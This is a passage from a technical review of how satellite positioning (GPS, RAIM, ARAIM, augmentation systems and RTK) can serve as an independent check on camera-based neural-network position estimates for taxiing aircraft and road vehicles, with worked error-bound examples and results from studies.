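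Between resets, the GPS monitor adds independent evidence. If the last reset was correct and the network fails afterwards, the measured velocity shows the aircraft moving away from the centreline. Engineers could keep the monitor more independent by accepting a reset only when it agrees with the receiver's own position to within the receiver's protection level. With a protection level of 10 m, though, this check would reject only large errors.

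The team later tested run-time assurance for collision avoidance with two Boeing test aircraft, one of which acted as the intruder (Cofer, 2023). The system assesses a neural network's avoidance path and can switch to one from a conventional planner. The engineers again included an intentionally defective network. Because the system checks planned paths around other traffic, it adds little evidence about checking a camera's position estimate.

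### A learned detector with a satellite fallback

In simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, a second neural network checks the camera images for signs of failure, and GPS supplies a position only after that network raises an alarm. The aircraft is the Cessna from the distance budget, again taxiing at 5 m/s.

To train the detector, the researchers needed to know which situations lead to failure. They recorded how TaxiNet would steer in about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover. Another network learned from these samples to approximate the set of starting points from which the aircraft would leave the runway within 10 seconds. This took about 15 hours, whereas they estimated that simulating a million full runs would take 70 days. Because the labels "safe" and "failure" come from this network, they are approximations too.

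The detector's training set contained 240,000 images taken on three runways in the morning and at night. Its test set contained evening images from those runways and two new ones. Recall is the share of failure images that trigger an alarm, and accuracy is the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly.

| Alarm threshold | Mean recall | Mean accuracy | Accuracy at San Francisco, clear / overcast |
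|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of 50% or more | 98.0% | 94.3% | 84.8% / 82.1% |
| Failure probability of 1.9% or more | 99.2% | 89.8% | 72.3% / 70.1% |
| Threshold reset using images from the test conditions | 99.5% | 87.3% | 67.0% / 64.8% |

The 1.9 per cent threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit from examples with known answers. The researchers chose the value that should catch at least 99.5 per cent of failure images. This guarantee applies only to images that resemble those examples. At Newark, one of the two new runways, the threshold caught 98.1 per cent of failure images in clear weather and 98.8 per cent under cloud.

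At San Francisco, the other new runway, the detector missed almost no failures with this threshold, but it raised false alarms on 28 to 30 per cent of all images. The images came from widely scattered positions and headings, so false alarms might be less frequent during normal taxiing. Even so, the result suggests that such a detector would often intervene needlessly at an unfamiliar airport.

The detector also uses the same input as the network it monitors. One test runway had yellow lines, which none of the training runways had. The lines caused TaxiNet to fail, and the detector did not predict those failures well. A position reference in the monitor would not have depended on the colour of the lines.

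### What the simulated GPS leaves out

In the satellite fallback, the same steering controller receives a GPS-based position and heading instead of the network's estimates:

(p_GPS, θ_GPS) = (p, θ) + ε.

Here *p* is the true cross-track error, θ is the true heading error, and ε is white noise with a variance of one, which in the study's units is a standard deviation of one metre in position and one degree in heading. The region from which the aircraft would leave the runway became much smaller, although the paper shows this only in a plot, without a percentage.

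A controller can easily tolerate white noise because each error is independent of the one before. With 25 readings per second, the average over one second has a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A position error above 5 m would occur about once in 19 hours and would be gone at the next reading.

Real satellite errors last much longer. With the time constant of about 100 seconds that Dunik and Orejas mention, an error would hardly change during the 10 seconds simulated. It would act as a bias, and the aircraft would settle that far to one side of the centreline. A 2 m bias would violate Boeing's 1.5 m requirement but leave the aircraft well inside the 10 m limit that the study used for one of its runways. A fault that caused a 12 m bias would steer the aircraft off that runway, but the simulation includes no such fault.

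The simulated signal is also always present and never late. A fallback that steers by GPS needs the signal when the camera has failed, so the chance of losing both matters more than the average quality of either. A delayed signal would give an out-of-date position, which can make steering oscillate.

Heading is another difficulty, because an ordinary receiver with one antenna measures the direction of travel, which it calculates from velocity. At 5 m/s, a sideways velocity error of 0.1 m/s shifts that direction by about one degree, so the assumed noise is plausible while the aircraft is moving. The error grows as the aircraft slows, and a stationary receiver gives no direction. The simulation also measures position from the true centreline, whereas a real system would need a surveyed map. The experiment therefore shows that the steering controller tolerates small random errors, but it does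 not show that a satellite fallback is safe.

The study's best-known result, a 42 per cent reduction in failures, came from a fallback that doesn't use GPS. It slows the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every image that triggers an alarm, and it cut the share of starting conditions that led off the runway from 25.75 to 14.83 per cent. This braking is so gentle that, at 25 images per second, an aircraft moving at 5 m/s would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop even if every image triggered an alarm. Firmer braking might have prevented more of the remaining failures, although some of those runs began too close to the edge for the aircraft to correct its path.

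### Camera error is a poor predictor of failure

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a simpler definition of failure, which labels an image dangerous if TaxiNet's estimate is wrong by more than a set amount. They compared these labels with the calculated outcome from each starting point. In some places the network's error was large, but the aircraft stayed on the runway because the steering controller corrected its path later. In others the error was small at the start, but the aircraft still left the runway. Changing the error threshold did not fix these mismatches.

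Disagreement among networks predicted danger no better. The researchers trained five versions of TaxiNet and treated a wide spread in their estimates as a warning. But all five confidently gave wrong estimates in some dangerous situations, and they disagreed in some harmless ones.

A consistency monitor with a perfect reference would make the same two kinds of mistake, because the difference it tests would be exactly the camera's error. The consequences of that error depend on how long it lasts and how much room the aircraft has. An error of 3 m in a single image hardly changes the path of an aircraft on the centreline, but an error of half a metre can matter if the aircraft is already near the edge and pointing outwards.

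However, the study judged each run by the error in its first image. A monitor that checked every image could still have caught the network's error if it grew later in the run. The finding counts against trusting a single comparison and supports running a state monitor alongside the consistency monitor.

One network's weaknesses may not apply to another. In the evening simulations, the aircraft's shadow had no significant effect on TaxiNet, although shadows had caused many of the failures that Fremont and colleagues found. The two groups used different versions of the network. They also defined failure differently, and leaving the runway is a less strict test than straying more than 1.5 m from the centreline.

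### Boeing's tests with a real aircraft

Boeing (2025) reports taxi tests with a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Engineers in a trailer sent digital taxi instructions to the aircraft. The crew either carried them out by hand or switched on an auto taxi function that steered the aircraft. The team simulated normal airport activity, so the tests did not expose the system to the real traffic of a busy airport.

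Boeing says only that auto taxi combines the digital instructions with information from "sensors and advanced systems". NASA adds that the aircraft followed the instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot, but doesn't name any sensors. Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes the systems as based on machine learning and links the tests to a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). None of these accounts gives the aircraft's source of position data, its cross-track error or how often the pilots had to intervene. In June 2025 Boeing's engineers were still analysing the data.

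The joint project examines two ways of operating an autonomous taxi system. Boeing describes a learned perception subsystem that detects and classifies objects and markings, and a control subsystem that uses this information to steer, accelerate and brake under a pilot's supervision. EASA gives more detail in a concept paper on machine learning that uses the system as a worked example. The system detects obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and Boeing plans to add cameras to classify them.

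According to EASA, the system uses its sensors to locate itself on an airport map, but the description doesn't specify which sensors. The system needs no equipment beyond what commercial airports already have, which seems to exclude specially installed markers. The airline's navigation database must supply an accurate map, and the pilots must make sure it is current. Satellite navigation is a likely source of position data, but the published material doesn't confirm this.

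In EASA's example, one member of the flight crew monitors the system and can override it at any time. The example includes no automatic comparison of the camera with a position reference. EASA promises further details in a report after the partnership ends.

The example also gives standard speed limits of 30 knots on straight taxiways and 10 knots in turns. The simulations of Chakraborty and colleagues used a speed of 5 m/s, or about 10 knots. At the same deceleration, an aircraft needs about nine times the distance to stop from 30 knots as from 10, so a monitor that reacts early enough in those simulations could react too late on a straight taxiway.

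In the Boeing patent *Aircraft positioning on a taxiway*, Staudinger, Callahan and colleagues (2021) describe more specifically how a camera and GPS might work together, although nothing published shows that the 2025 aircraft used their method. They describe GPS as the main source of position for autonomous taxiing, but say that its accuracy is limited and that weather or interference can interrupt its signal. Their neural network estimates cross-track error from cameras on both wings, and some versions of the system use this estimate to correct the GPS position.

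This reverses the roles of an independent check, and using the corrected position to monitor the camera would hide camera errors. Suppose the correction moves the GPS position a fraction *w* of the way towards the camera's estimate. The remaining difference between the two is

d = (1 − w)(e_c − e_r),

where e_c and e_r are the original errors of the camera and GPS. If *w* is 0.8 and GPS is exactly right, a camera error of 8 m leaves a difference of only 1.6 m. That is below the 2.6 m alarm threshold in the earlier worked example, so the monitor would stay silent. Engineers who want to use GPS as a check have to take its position before the camera corrects it.

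Training can create a similar link, because the patent suggests labelling the training images with positions from a high-accuracy GPS unit. If the antenna's location were measured wrongly, the network and any monitor that relied on the same measurement would share the error, as they would with a faulty map.

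## How well can satellite positioning bound its own error?

A monitor that uses satellite positioning as its reference depends on the receiver's protection level. Much of the calculation behind that level checks whether measurements from different satellites agree. This check works well under open sky, where faults are rare and usually affect one satellite at a time, but much less well between tall buildings, which can reflect several signals at once.

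### From signal timing to position

Engineers call the distance that a receiver calculates from a signal's travel time a pseudorange, because it includes the effect of the receiver's clock error:

ρ_i = |s_i − p| + c·δ + ε_i.

Here s_i is the broadcast position of satellite *i*, p is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light, δ is the receiver's clock error and ε_i is the remaining error. The receiver can solve for δ because it is the same for every satellite. ε_i varies between satellites and shifts the computed position.

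A satellite clock that is wrong by 10 nanoseconds adds 3 m to the pseudorange. An error in the broadcast orbit adds only the part along the line from the satellite to the receiver, so its effect varies from place to place. The ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, also delays the signal. The delay rises with solar activity and differs between radio frequencies, so a receiver that uses two frequencies can measure and remove most of it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, or ICAO (2021), proposed adding such receivers to its standards. Multipath error occurs when copies of the signal bounce off the ground or a wall, arrive late and distort the timing of the direct signal.

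The position error also depends on where the satellites are. If they are all in one part of the sky, small range errors produce large position errors.

GPS is accurate under open sky. The US Federal Aviation Administration measured its errors at stations around the world in the last quarter of 2020 and published the results in its *Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance Analysis Report* (2021). Horizontal error was worst in Bogotá, where 95 per cent of the time it stayed within 4.28 m. Vertical error was worst at Usuda, Japan, where the 95 per cent figure was 5.67 m.

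### Looking for disagreement between satellites

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses surplus satellites to look for faults. The receiver starts from a rough position, predicts each pseudorange, and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. For small corrections the differences follow a linear model, which Beyer Bruvik and colleagues write as

z = Hx + v + f.

The vector z holds the differences, each divided by its standard deviation. The vector x holds the corrections to position and clock, and the matrix H describes how each correction would change each pseudorange. Ordinary noise is v, and f holds any faults. The least-squares estimate of x is H⁺z, where H⁺ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ. The part of the measurements that this estimate fails to explain is the residual:

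r = z − HH⁺z = (I − HH⁺)(v + f).

With *n* satellites, *m* unknowns and no fault, the squared length of the residual r follows a chi-square distribution with *n* − *m* degrees of freedom. Engineers choose a false-alarm rate and use that distribution to find the matching threshold. The receiver raises an alarm when the squared length exceeds the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that a vehicle needs only its sideways position and its clock error, and that five satellites lie in a line across its path. When the vehicle moves one metre to the right, the five pseudoranges change by −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m. Each pseudorange has an ordinary error with a standard deviation of 2 m. Five measurements and two unknowns leave three degrees of freedom, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per test gives a threshold of 10.2 m for the length of the residual.

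A fault on one satellite shifts the estimated position and lengthens the residual. The ratio of the first effect to the second, called the slope, shows how far the fault can shift the position before the test detects it.

| Faulty satellite | Position error per metre of fault | Residual per metre of fault | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost (±0.8) | 0.50 m | 0.63 m | 0.79 |
| Next (±0.4) | 0.25 m | 0.84 m | 0.30 |
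| Middle (0) | 0 m | 0.89 m | 0 |

Faults on the outermost satellites are the most dangerous because these satellites have the strongest influence on the position and the fewest others to check them against. Suppose engineers allow the test to miss 1 fault in 1,000. Because noise can shorten the residual, a fault must produce a residual of about 16 m for the test to catch it that reliably. On an outermost satellite this takes a fault of 25.4 m, which moves the position by 12.7 m. The protection level is this worst undetected error plus an allowance for ordinary noise, whose standard deviation in the sideways position is 1.6 m. If each satellite has a fault 1 time in 100,000, the chance of a fault that the test misses is 1 in 100 million per satellite.

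### Faults that leave no residual

Suppose the five pseudoranges have errors of −16, −8, 0, 8 and 16 m. A 20 m move to the right would change the pseudoranges by exactly these amounts, so the estimated position shifts 20 m to the right and the residual is no larger than it would be without the fault.

Any fault of the form f = Hd, where d is a change in position and clock error, disappears from the residual because (I − HH⁺)H is zero. Equal errors on all the satellites are harmless because they change only the receiver's clock estimate, but other faults of this form shift the computed position. As Beyer Bruvik and colleagues point out, if f can be anything, the protection level is infinite. RAIM can give a finite bound only by restricting faults to a list of possibilities, such as one faulty satellite at a time.

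With only four satellites, a fault on one leaves no residual, because four pseudoranges can always fit four unknowns exactly. According to Garmin's *What Is RAIM and How Does It Affect Approach Operations?* (2026), the receiver must track at least five satellites to detect a fault and at least six to remove the faulty one. Joerger and Pervan note in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM* that removal lowers the risk of an interruption but raises the integrity risk, because the receiver keeps operating when it would otherwise have stopped.

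### Solution separation and advanced RAIM

Solution separation, the leave-one-out comparison described earlier, checks each listed fault directly. If only the omitted satellites are faulty, the position recalculated without them is unaffected, so a small separation between it and the all-satellite position means the fault has caused little error in the all-satellite position.

In the example, leaving out an outermost satellite raises the standard deviation of the sideways position from 1.6 to 2.2 m. The separation between the two positions has a standard deviation of 1.6 m, and its alarm threshold is 7.5 m when the same false-alarm rate is shared among five tests. The true error could therefore reach almost 7.5 m plus the error of the recalculated position without triggering an alarm.

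Advanced RAIM (ARAIM) gives each fault on the list a probability. The protection level PL is then the value that satisfies

2Q(PL/σ₀) + Σ p_m·Q((PL − T_m)/σ_m) = allowed integrity risk,

where Q(*y*) is the chance that a bell-curve error exceeds *y* standard deviations on one side. The first term covers ordinary noise, with σ₀ the standard deviation using all satellites. Each further term covers a fault *m*, with its probability p_m, its separation threshold T_m and the standard deviation σ_m of the position without the suspect satellites. The full version also allows for small constant errors in the pseudoranges. If each satellite in the example is faulty 1 time in 100,000 and the allowed risk is 1 in 10 million, the protection level is 13.3 m.

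The protection level depends more on which faults are on the list than on their assumed probabilities. If each satellite were faulty 1 time in 1,000, the terms for single faults would add only about 3 m. But two of the five satellites would be faulty together about 1 time in 100,000, which is 100 times the allowed risk. The receiver would therefore have to test every pair as well, raising the protection level to about 22 m.

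Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons*, calculated the same effect for a drive in Hong Kong. They allowed a risk of 1 in 10 million and assumed that a satellite is faulty 1 time in 100,000 and a whole constellation, such as GPS or Galileo, 1 time in 10,000. Testing only for satellite faults, singly and in pairs, left a risk of 3 in 10,000 uncovered. This exceeded the allowed risk, so no protection level was possible. Testing for constellation faults as well, without any combinations, made one possible, but the untested combinations used up 88 per cent of the allowed risk. Testing all pairs of events reduced the uncovered risk to about 1 in 100 billion.

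The receiver can't determine the fault probabilities by itself. In *Advanced RAIM User Algorithm Description*, Blanch, Walter and colleagues (2012) have it read them from an integrity support message and use them to work out which faults to test for. They present ARAIM as a way to provide vertical guidance worldwide with less ground equipment than satellite-based augmentation needs. They also advise keeping a chi-square test alongside the separation tests.

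### What ground stations add

A satellite-based augmentation system (SBAS), such as EGNOS or the American WAAS, monitors the satellites from reference stations at surveyed points. An error in a satellite's clock or orbit shows up there as a wrong distance, even if it would leave no residual in an aircraft's receiver. The system broadcasts corrections and separate bounds on the errors that remain in the orbits, the clocks and the ionosphere. For the ionosphere, it gives the delay at points on a grid 350 km above the ground, and the receiver adjusts these values for the angle of each signal.

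The receiver combines these bounds into a standard deviation for its position and, for the vertical direction, multiplies it by about 5.3. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true vertical error exceeds the result is 1 in 10 million. The ground system must ensure that the broadcast figures are large enough, which is the hard part.

The European Union commits to keeping position errors on EGNOS approaches within 3 m horizontally and 4 m vertically 95 per cent of the time. EGNOS does not meet ICAO's continuity requirement. Even in the core of the service area, the EU's commitment allows up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of an interruption in any 15 seconds, about 12 times ICAO's limit. For approaches lasting 150 seconds, that is up to about 1 interruption per 1,000 approaches. ICAO lets authorities publish approaches anyway if they take measures to manage the interruptions. A receiver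 may also need up to five minutes after it is switched on to collect the ionospheric corrections, so a monitor may not have the full service at first. EGNOS corrects only GPS, but will add Galileo and a second frequency.

A ground-based augmentation system (GBAS) does a similar job for a single airport. Its reference receivers stand on or near the airfield, and a radio transmitter sends the corrections to approaching aircraft. Because the aircraft are close, the signals they receive pass through nearly the same atmosphere as those reaching the station. ICAO (2018) amended its standards so that GBAS could support Category II and III approaches, which continue lower than Category I before the pilot must see the runway. CAAP (2020), the Philippine aviation authority's version of the rules, sets requirements for Category III beyond the general ones for satellite signals.

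The European Union's 2024 service definition gives ICAO's limits for the approaches that EGNOS supports. A non-precision approach has no vertical guidance. An APV-I approach has vertical guidance, but its requirements are looser than those of Category I.

| Approach | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Integrity risk | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-precision | 556 m | none | 1 in 10 million per hour | 10 s |
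| APV-I | 40 m | 50 m | 2 in 10 million per approach | 10 s |
| Category I | 40 m | 10 to 35 m | 2 in 10 million per approach | 6 s |

RAIM alone is enough for a non-precision approach. According to Garmin, pilots must abandon that approach if RAIM is unavailable when they reach the start of the final descent. For Category I approaches with a vertical limit above 10 m, the chance of a vertical error above 10 m must also stay below 1 in 10 million in normal operation.

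These limits suit an aircraft whose pilot will see the runway before landing. A runway 45 m wide extends 22.5 m on each side of its centreline, so a position error of 30 m could put an aircraft off the runway while still meeting the horizontal limit. The table gives no limits for taxiing. The European Union also treats use by anyone outside aviation as beyond the conditions of the service, so a carmaker can't rely on the same commitment.

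### Reflections in a city street

Neither kind of augmentation can correct errors caused by signals reflecting near the vehicle, because the reference stations are elsewhere and don't receive those reflections. The European Union warns that reflections in cities can shift an EGNOS position by a few tens of metres, and that slow or stationary users are affected most.

Suppose a car is 15 m from a tall glass building, and buildings across the street block the direct path from a satellite 30 degrees above the horizon. The signal can still reach the car by bouncing off the glass, which lengthens its path by 2 × 15 × cos 30°, or 26 m. Engineers call this non-line-of-sight reception. The receiver has no direct signal to compare with the reflection, so the reflection adds the full 26 m to the pseudorange.

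The same buildings may block two satellites on that side of the sky. In the five-satellite example, adding 26 m to both pseudoranges on one side moves the position by 19.5 m, and the chi-square test misses this about 1 time in 70. When it does, the error exceeds the 13.3 m protection level, which was calculated only for faults in one satellite at a time.

A longer list helps only while enough good satellites remain. If each of the five signals had a 1 in 10 chance of being a reflection, four or more would be reflections about 1 time in 2,000. Leaving out four satellites leaves one, which can't determine both position and clock error, so no protection level could meet an allowed risk of 1 in 10 million. Real receivers track more satellites, but one building can block several neighbouring satellites, so their errors aren't independent and multiplying the separate probabilities underestimates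 the risk.

One response is to identify the satellites in direct view and ignore the others. *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*, a 2026 survey, covers ways of inferring which satellites are in direct view from several kinds of data. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that uses three-dimensional city models. If the vehicle used a camera for this, though, the satellite reference would no longer be independent of cameras, and glare could affect both the reference and the camera-based controller.

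### Two drives in Hong Kong

Hu and colleagues tested their protection levels on a 21.8 km road route and on a 4.5 km route through a dense district where buildings hid nearly 70 per cent of the sky. Their system combines pseudoranges and inertial sensor readings from the previous 15 seconds, so the vehicle's recent motion limits how far a bad signal can move the position. It also screens out suspicious measurements before it calculates the bound. In the dense district, about 35 satellites were high enough to use, but the position solution used only 11.7 pseudoranges on average.

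| Horizontal result | Road route | Dense district |
|---|---|---|
| Mean protection level | 12.9 m | 26.0 m |
| 95th percentile of protection level | 16.7 m | 59.9 m |
| Largest error while the bound was valid | 11.7 m | 56.5 m |
| Errors above a valid bound | 0 of 1,310 | 0 of 1,241 |
| Availability with a 15 m alert limit | 87.7% | 20.8% |
| Mean protection level, satellites and basic RAIM only | 42.9 m | 192.9 m |

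The bounds held, but in the dense district they were usually too large to use. The 15 m limit is within the range Hu and colleagues cite for loose safety-critical uses on roads. Raising the limit to 60 m increased availability in the dense district to 79 per cent. The system had no position for 231 of the 1,493 seconds. Basic RAIM without the inertial sensor never met the 15 m limit on either route, but the comparison is only approximate because its risk calculation differs.

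The measured error exceeded a simpler bound, which left out the terms for faults and constant errors, once. This happened on the road route, where the error was 9.996 m and the simpler bound was 9.974 m. The 2 cm difference is smaller than the uncertainty of the reference trajectory, so it doesn't prove that the bound failed, but it shows that the bound had no margin. The full bound at that moment was 10.4 m.

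The absence of failures is weaker evidence than it would be if every measurement were independent. The errors changed so slowly that the road route provided only about 24 independent horizontal samples, and the dense district about 44. With no failures in 24 samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 8 at 95 per cent confidence. Hu and colleagues therefore treat the drives as a check on consistency and do not claim to have validated a risk of 1 in 10 million. The true position was also less certain in the dense district, where the reference system's accuracy is not guaranteed.

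Slowly changing errors also matter for a camera check. On the road route, the system's position averaged 7.2 m too far north and 2.7 m too far east, with much smaller scatter around those values. Positions calculated from satellites alone had almost the same offset. Hu and colleagues consider leftover ionospheric delay a likely cause. About 79 per cent of the horizontal errors exceeded three times the system's calculated standard deviation, whereas a normal distribution would put only 0.27 per cent beyond that limit. A consistency monitor that set its threshold from that standard deviation would raise false alarms for most of the drive.

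The researchers also added artificial faults to the road data. The system removed a 60 m jump on one satellite before calculating the bound. When they added errors from −80 to +80 m to several GPS satellites at once, the system took six seconds to raise an alarm, but the bound still held in the meantime. In another test, they added 30 m to one satellite and subtracted 30 m from another for one second. The system did not detect this fault, but the position error of 9.6 m was within the protection level of 14.1 m.

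The separation test handles lasting faults less well because it omits only a satellite's latest measurement. If a reflection has lasted several seconds, it has already affected the 15-second history, so the recalculated position still contains part of the error. Hu and colleagues leave this problem for future work. They also took their fault probabilities from an existing threat model for ARAIM and did not measure how often Hong Kong's buildings reflect signals.

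### Camera errors that a satellite receiver can reveal

Ordinary satellite positioning can show that a camera has led an aircraft to the wrong runway. If two parallel runways are 200 m apart, a position bounded to 40 m is enough to tell which one the aircraft is approaching. A bound just under the non-precision limit of 556 m would be too loose to tell them apart, so the monitor has to compare the actual protection level with the distance between the runways.

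Detecting that an aircraft is about to leave the runway is harder. In the earlier example of a taxiing aircraft, drift and braking took up 7.4 m of the distance to the edge with a 6-second time to alert. With a lateral limit of 10 m and a protection level of 10 m, the monitor would trigger braking while the aircraft was still on the centreline. With a limit of 20 m and the same protection level, the aircraft could be 2.6 m off the centreline before the monitor triggered braking.

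Comparing the satellite position with the camera's has similar limits. If the error at the FAA's worst station were the same in every horizontal direction, its sideways standard deviation would be about 1.75 m. With the camera scatter and false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the alarm threshold would be 8.0 m, so the eight-metre camera error caused by a shadow would trigger an alarm in only about half the tests. Repeating the test a second later would add little information because satellite errors change slowly. With a protection level of 10 m, only camera errors above 18 m would be sure to raise an alarm, within the allowed integrity risk.

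The error bound is too large to check which lane a car is in. The lateral alert limit for a mid-size car on a freeway is 0.72 m, and the mean protection level on the Hong Kong road route was 18 times that. Part of the gap comes from combining the east and north bounds conservatively. Racelis (2022) derives a tighter horizontal bound, and a lane check needs only the sideways component. If the two components were equal, each would be about 9 m, still more than 12 times the limit. In a city, an ordinary receiver could detect that a camera matching landmarks to a map has placed the car in the wrong street, if the streets are far enough apart, but not that it has placed the car in the wrong lane.

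## Does centimetre-level RTK make a better check?

RTK cuts the usual error of a satellite position from metres to about a centimetre, which is accurate enough to locate a car within its lane. Under open sky, with a base station nearby, that makes it a much better check on a camera. It is less dependable between buildings or under trees, where the receiver can calculate a position that is half a metre wrong and still report centimetre precision.

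### Counting wavelengths

Besides timing the code, an RTK receiver measures the phase of the 19 cm carrier wave, meaning how far through its cycle the wave is on arrival. The receiver can locate itself within a cycle to a few millimetres. But all cycles look alike, so it doesn't know how many whole ones lie between it and the satellite. In metres, the measurement is

λφ = r + c(δ − δ_s) + λN + ε.

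Here λ is the wavelength, φ is the measured phase in cycles, and r is the distance to the satellite. δ and δ_s are the clock errors of the receiver and the satellite, N is the unknown whole number, and ε is the combined error from the atmosphere, reflections and noise. N stays constant while the receiver tracks the signal without a break.

The receiver removes most of the other unknowns with two subtractions. For each satellite, it first subtracts the base station's measurement from its own, which cancels the errors they share, including δ_s. It then picks one satellite as a pivot and subtracts the pivot's result from all the others, which cancels both receivers' clock errors. The unknown numbers are still whole, since the difference between two whole numbers is whole. But an error in the pivot's signal enters every difference, a drawback that Hu and Wu (2026) take into account in *SeA-RVINS*.

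### Float and fixed solutions

At first the receiver treats the unknown numbers as if they could have fractions, and estimates them together with its position, relying on the coarser code measurements. Engineers call the result a float solution. To get a fixed solution, the receiver has to find the right whole numbers. Rounding each estimate separately works badly because their errors are correlated, so the receiver searches for the set *n* that minimises

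q(n) = (N̂ − n)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (N̂ − n),

where N̂ holds the float estimates and Q describes their uncertainties and correlations. *Centimeter-level Positioning by Instantaneous Lidar-aided GNSS Ambiguity Resolution* (2022) uses the standard search method, called LAMBDA, and notes that an acceptance test has to follow it.

The ratio test, a common choice, divides q for the second-best set by q for the best, and accepts the best set if the ratio exceeds a threshold, often 3. If the ratio is too low, the receiver stays in float. Passing the test means only that the best set fits clearly better than the second-best, so the accepted set can still be wrong.

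Engineers can also calculate the chance that the search succeeds. *SN-ASMO* (2026) gives the usual formula,

P = Π [2Φ(1/(2σ_i)) − 1],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ_i is the uncertainty of each number in cycles, once the numbers before it are known. For ten numbers with an uncertainty of 0.2 cycles each, the search succeeds 88 per cent of the time. At 0.1 cycles it fails only about 6 times in a million. But the formula assumes errors that average zero, and a reflection can push the float estimates in one direction for a long time.

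### A wrong fix that fits

In the earlier example, the distances to five satellites change by −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m when the vehicle moves one metre to the right. If the receiver miscounts the whole wavelengths for one of the outermost satellites by one, the computed position shifts by 9.5 cm. This mistake is easy to detect because it leaves a 12 cm residual in measurements that are good to millimetres.

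Suppose instead that the five numbers are wrong by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The distances are then off by −38, −19, 0, 19 and 38 cm, exactly the changes that a sideways move of 47.5 cm would produce, so the residual does not grow. *Low-Cost Inertial Aiding for Deep-Urban Tightly-Coupled Multi-Antenna Precise GNSS* (Yoder and Humphreys, 2022) assumes 6 mm of noise in a phase measurement from a satellite overhead. With that much noise in each measurement, the receiver would report a standard deviation of about 0.7 cm, but its true error would be about 70 times that.

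The ratio test can accept this set. Suppose a lasting reflection has shifted the float position 45 cm sideways, while the receiver estimates that the position is accurate to within 10 cm. The wrong set lies 2.5 cm from the float position and the right one 45 cm from it. Phase noise adds about 3 to q in both cases, so q is about 3.1 for the wrong set and 23.3 for the right one. The ratio is 7.6, so the wrong set passes easily.

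A second carrier frequency, with a wavelength of 24 cm, helps because a shift of 47.5 cm does not match a set of whole numbers at that wavelength. The nearest wrong position that fits both frequencies to within a few millimetres is about 4.3 m away, so the code measurements have a better chance of ruling it out.

A wrong fix harms the monitor more when the camera is more precise. With the earlier camera scatter of 0.5 m, the alarm threshold is 2.2 m, and a half-metre error in the reference makes only a modest difference. A lane check needs a more precise camera. If its scatter is 0.1 m, the threshold falls to 0.44 m, and the wrong fix would usually raise an alarm even when the camera is working correctly. If the camera were also wrong by 0.9 m in the same direction, about half the tests would raise no alarm, although the camera's error exceeds the 0.72 m lateral alert limit for a car on a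 freeway.

### Millimetre errors, metre bounds

Zhang, Billet and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of RTK Augmentation and INS Integration on GNSS Positioning Accuracy*, kept a receiver stationary at three points in turn. In RTK fixed mode, it reported uncertainties of 5 to 7 mm, and its positions scattered by about 2 mm. Without RTK, its average error was 1.2 m north and 0.6 m east. But they had no independent survey of the points and used the average fixed position as the truth, so a constant offset in the fixed solution could not have shown up.

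Protection levels are much larger than these figures. Several studies calculate them for PPP-RTK, a related method in which a network of reference stations estimates the satellite clocks, signal biases and atmospheric delays separately and sends them to every user in the area. The receiver corrects its own measurements, so it doesn't depend on a single nearby base station and can discard one faulty measurement without affecting the others. Lin, Chu and colleagues (2025) rate PPP-RTK as less accurate in real time than network RTK, which uses several stations to simulate a base station close to the user.

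Elsayed, El-Mowafy and colleagues (2025), in *A Combination of Classification Robust Adaptive Kalman Filter with PPP-RTK*, added up to four faults at once to the measurements, some as large as 200 m. Their filter reduced the weight of the faulty measurements, and the horizontal error never exceeded 6 mm. In a second study, Elsayed, El-Mowafy and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Protection Level for Precise Positioning Using PPP-RTK*, calculated bounds for ten reference stations:

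| Faults the bound allows for | Protection level | Protection level divided by actual error |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.05 to 0.1 m | 30 |
| Two at a time | 1 to 10 m | 3,700 |

The actual errors were a few millimetres at most in both cases. Only the list of faults changed, which determined whether the bound was within the 0.72 m limit. The receivers were also stationary, and a car in traffic would have worse signals.

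A bound for RTK also needs a term for wrong fixes. If the allowed risk is 1 in 10 million and the receiver fixes wrongly 3 times in 1,000, the bound has to be wide enough to contain the wrong positions, which removes most of the benefit of fixing. *SN-ASMO* therefore penalises a wrong fix far more than staying in float, and does not count a higher fix rate as an improvement if wrong fixes rise with it.

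The ionosphere is another source of error. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling of PPP-RTK Derived Ionospheric Residuals*, compared coarse and fine grids of ionospheric corrections in two Chinese provinces. Using the fine grid's uncertainties raised availability to 94.7 per cent and cut misleading and hazardous results by more than 80 per cent. The error bounds had therefore been failing before, and a user could not have detected this from the position alone. Du, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated ionospheric delay processing strategy for PPP-RTK*, still describe these uncertainties as hard to characterise.

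Commercial services have done well in road tests. Saleh and colleagues cite a trial of Trimble's RTX service with horizontal errors below 0.5 m for 95 per cent of the time, protection levels below a metre and no integrity failures. As with landing approaches, though, no practical amount of testing could confirm the failure rate. A Wuhan vehicle trial described in GPS World reached errors under 5 cm, in a study with fix rates above 98 per cent, but these accuracy results don't show how often rare errors occur.

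### Fields, forests and streets

RTK accuracy can vary from day to day with the same equipment. *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) reports horizontal accuracies for a field robot of 1.4 cm in fixed mode, 9 cm in float mode and 1.5 m without RTK corrections. The robot was without corrections for 3.6 per cent of the recording time on the first day and 13.6 per cent on the second. For another 0.8 per cent of the second day's recording time, its position was unusable, with errors of up to 33 m. The cause remained unclear, though the receiver had lost many satellites at the time.

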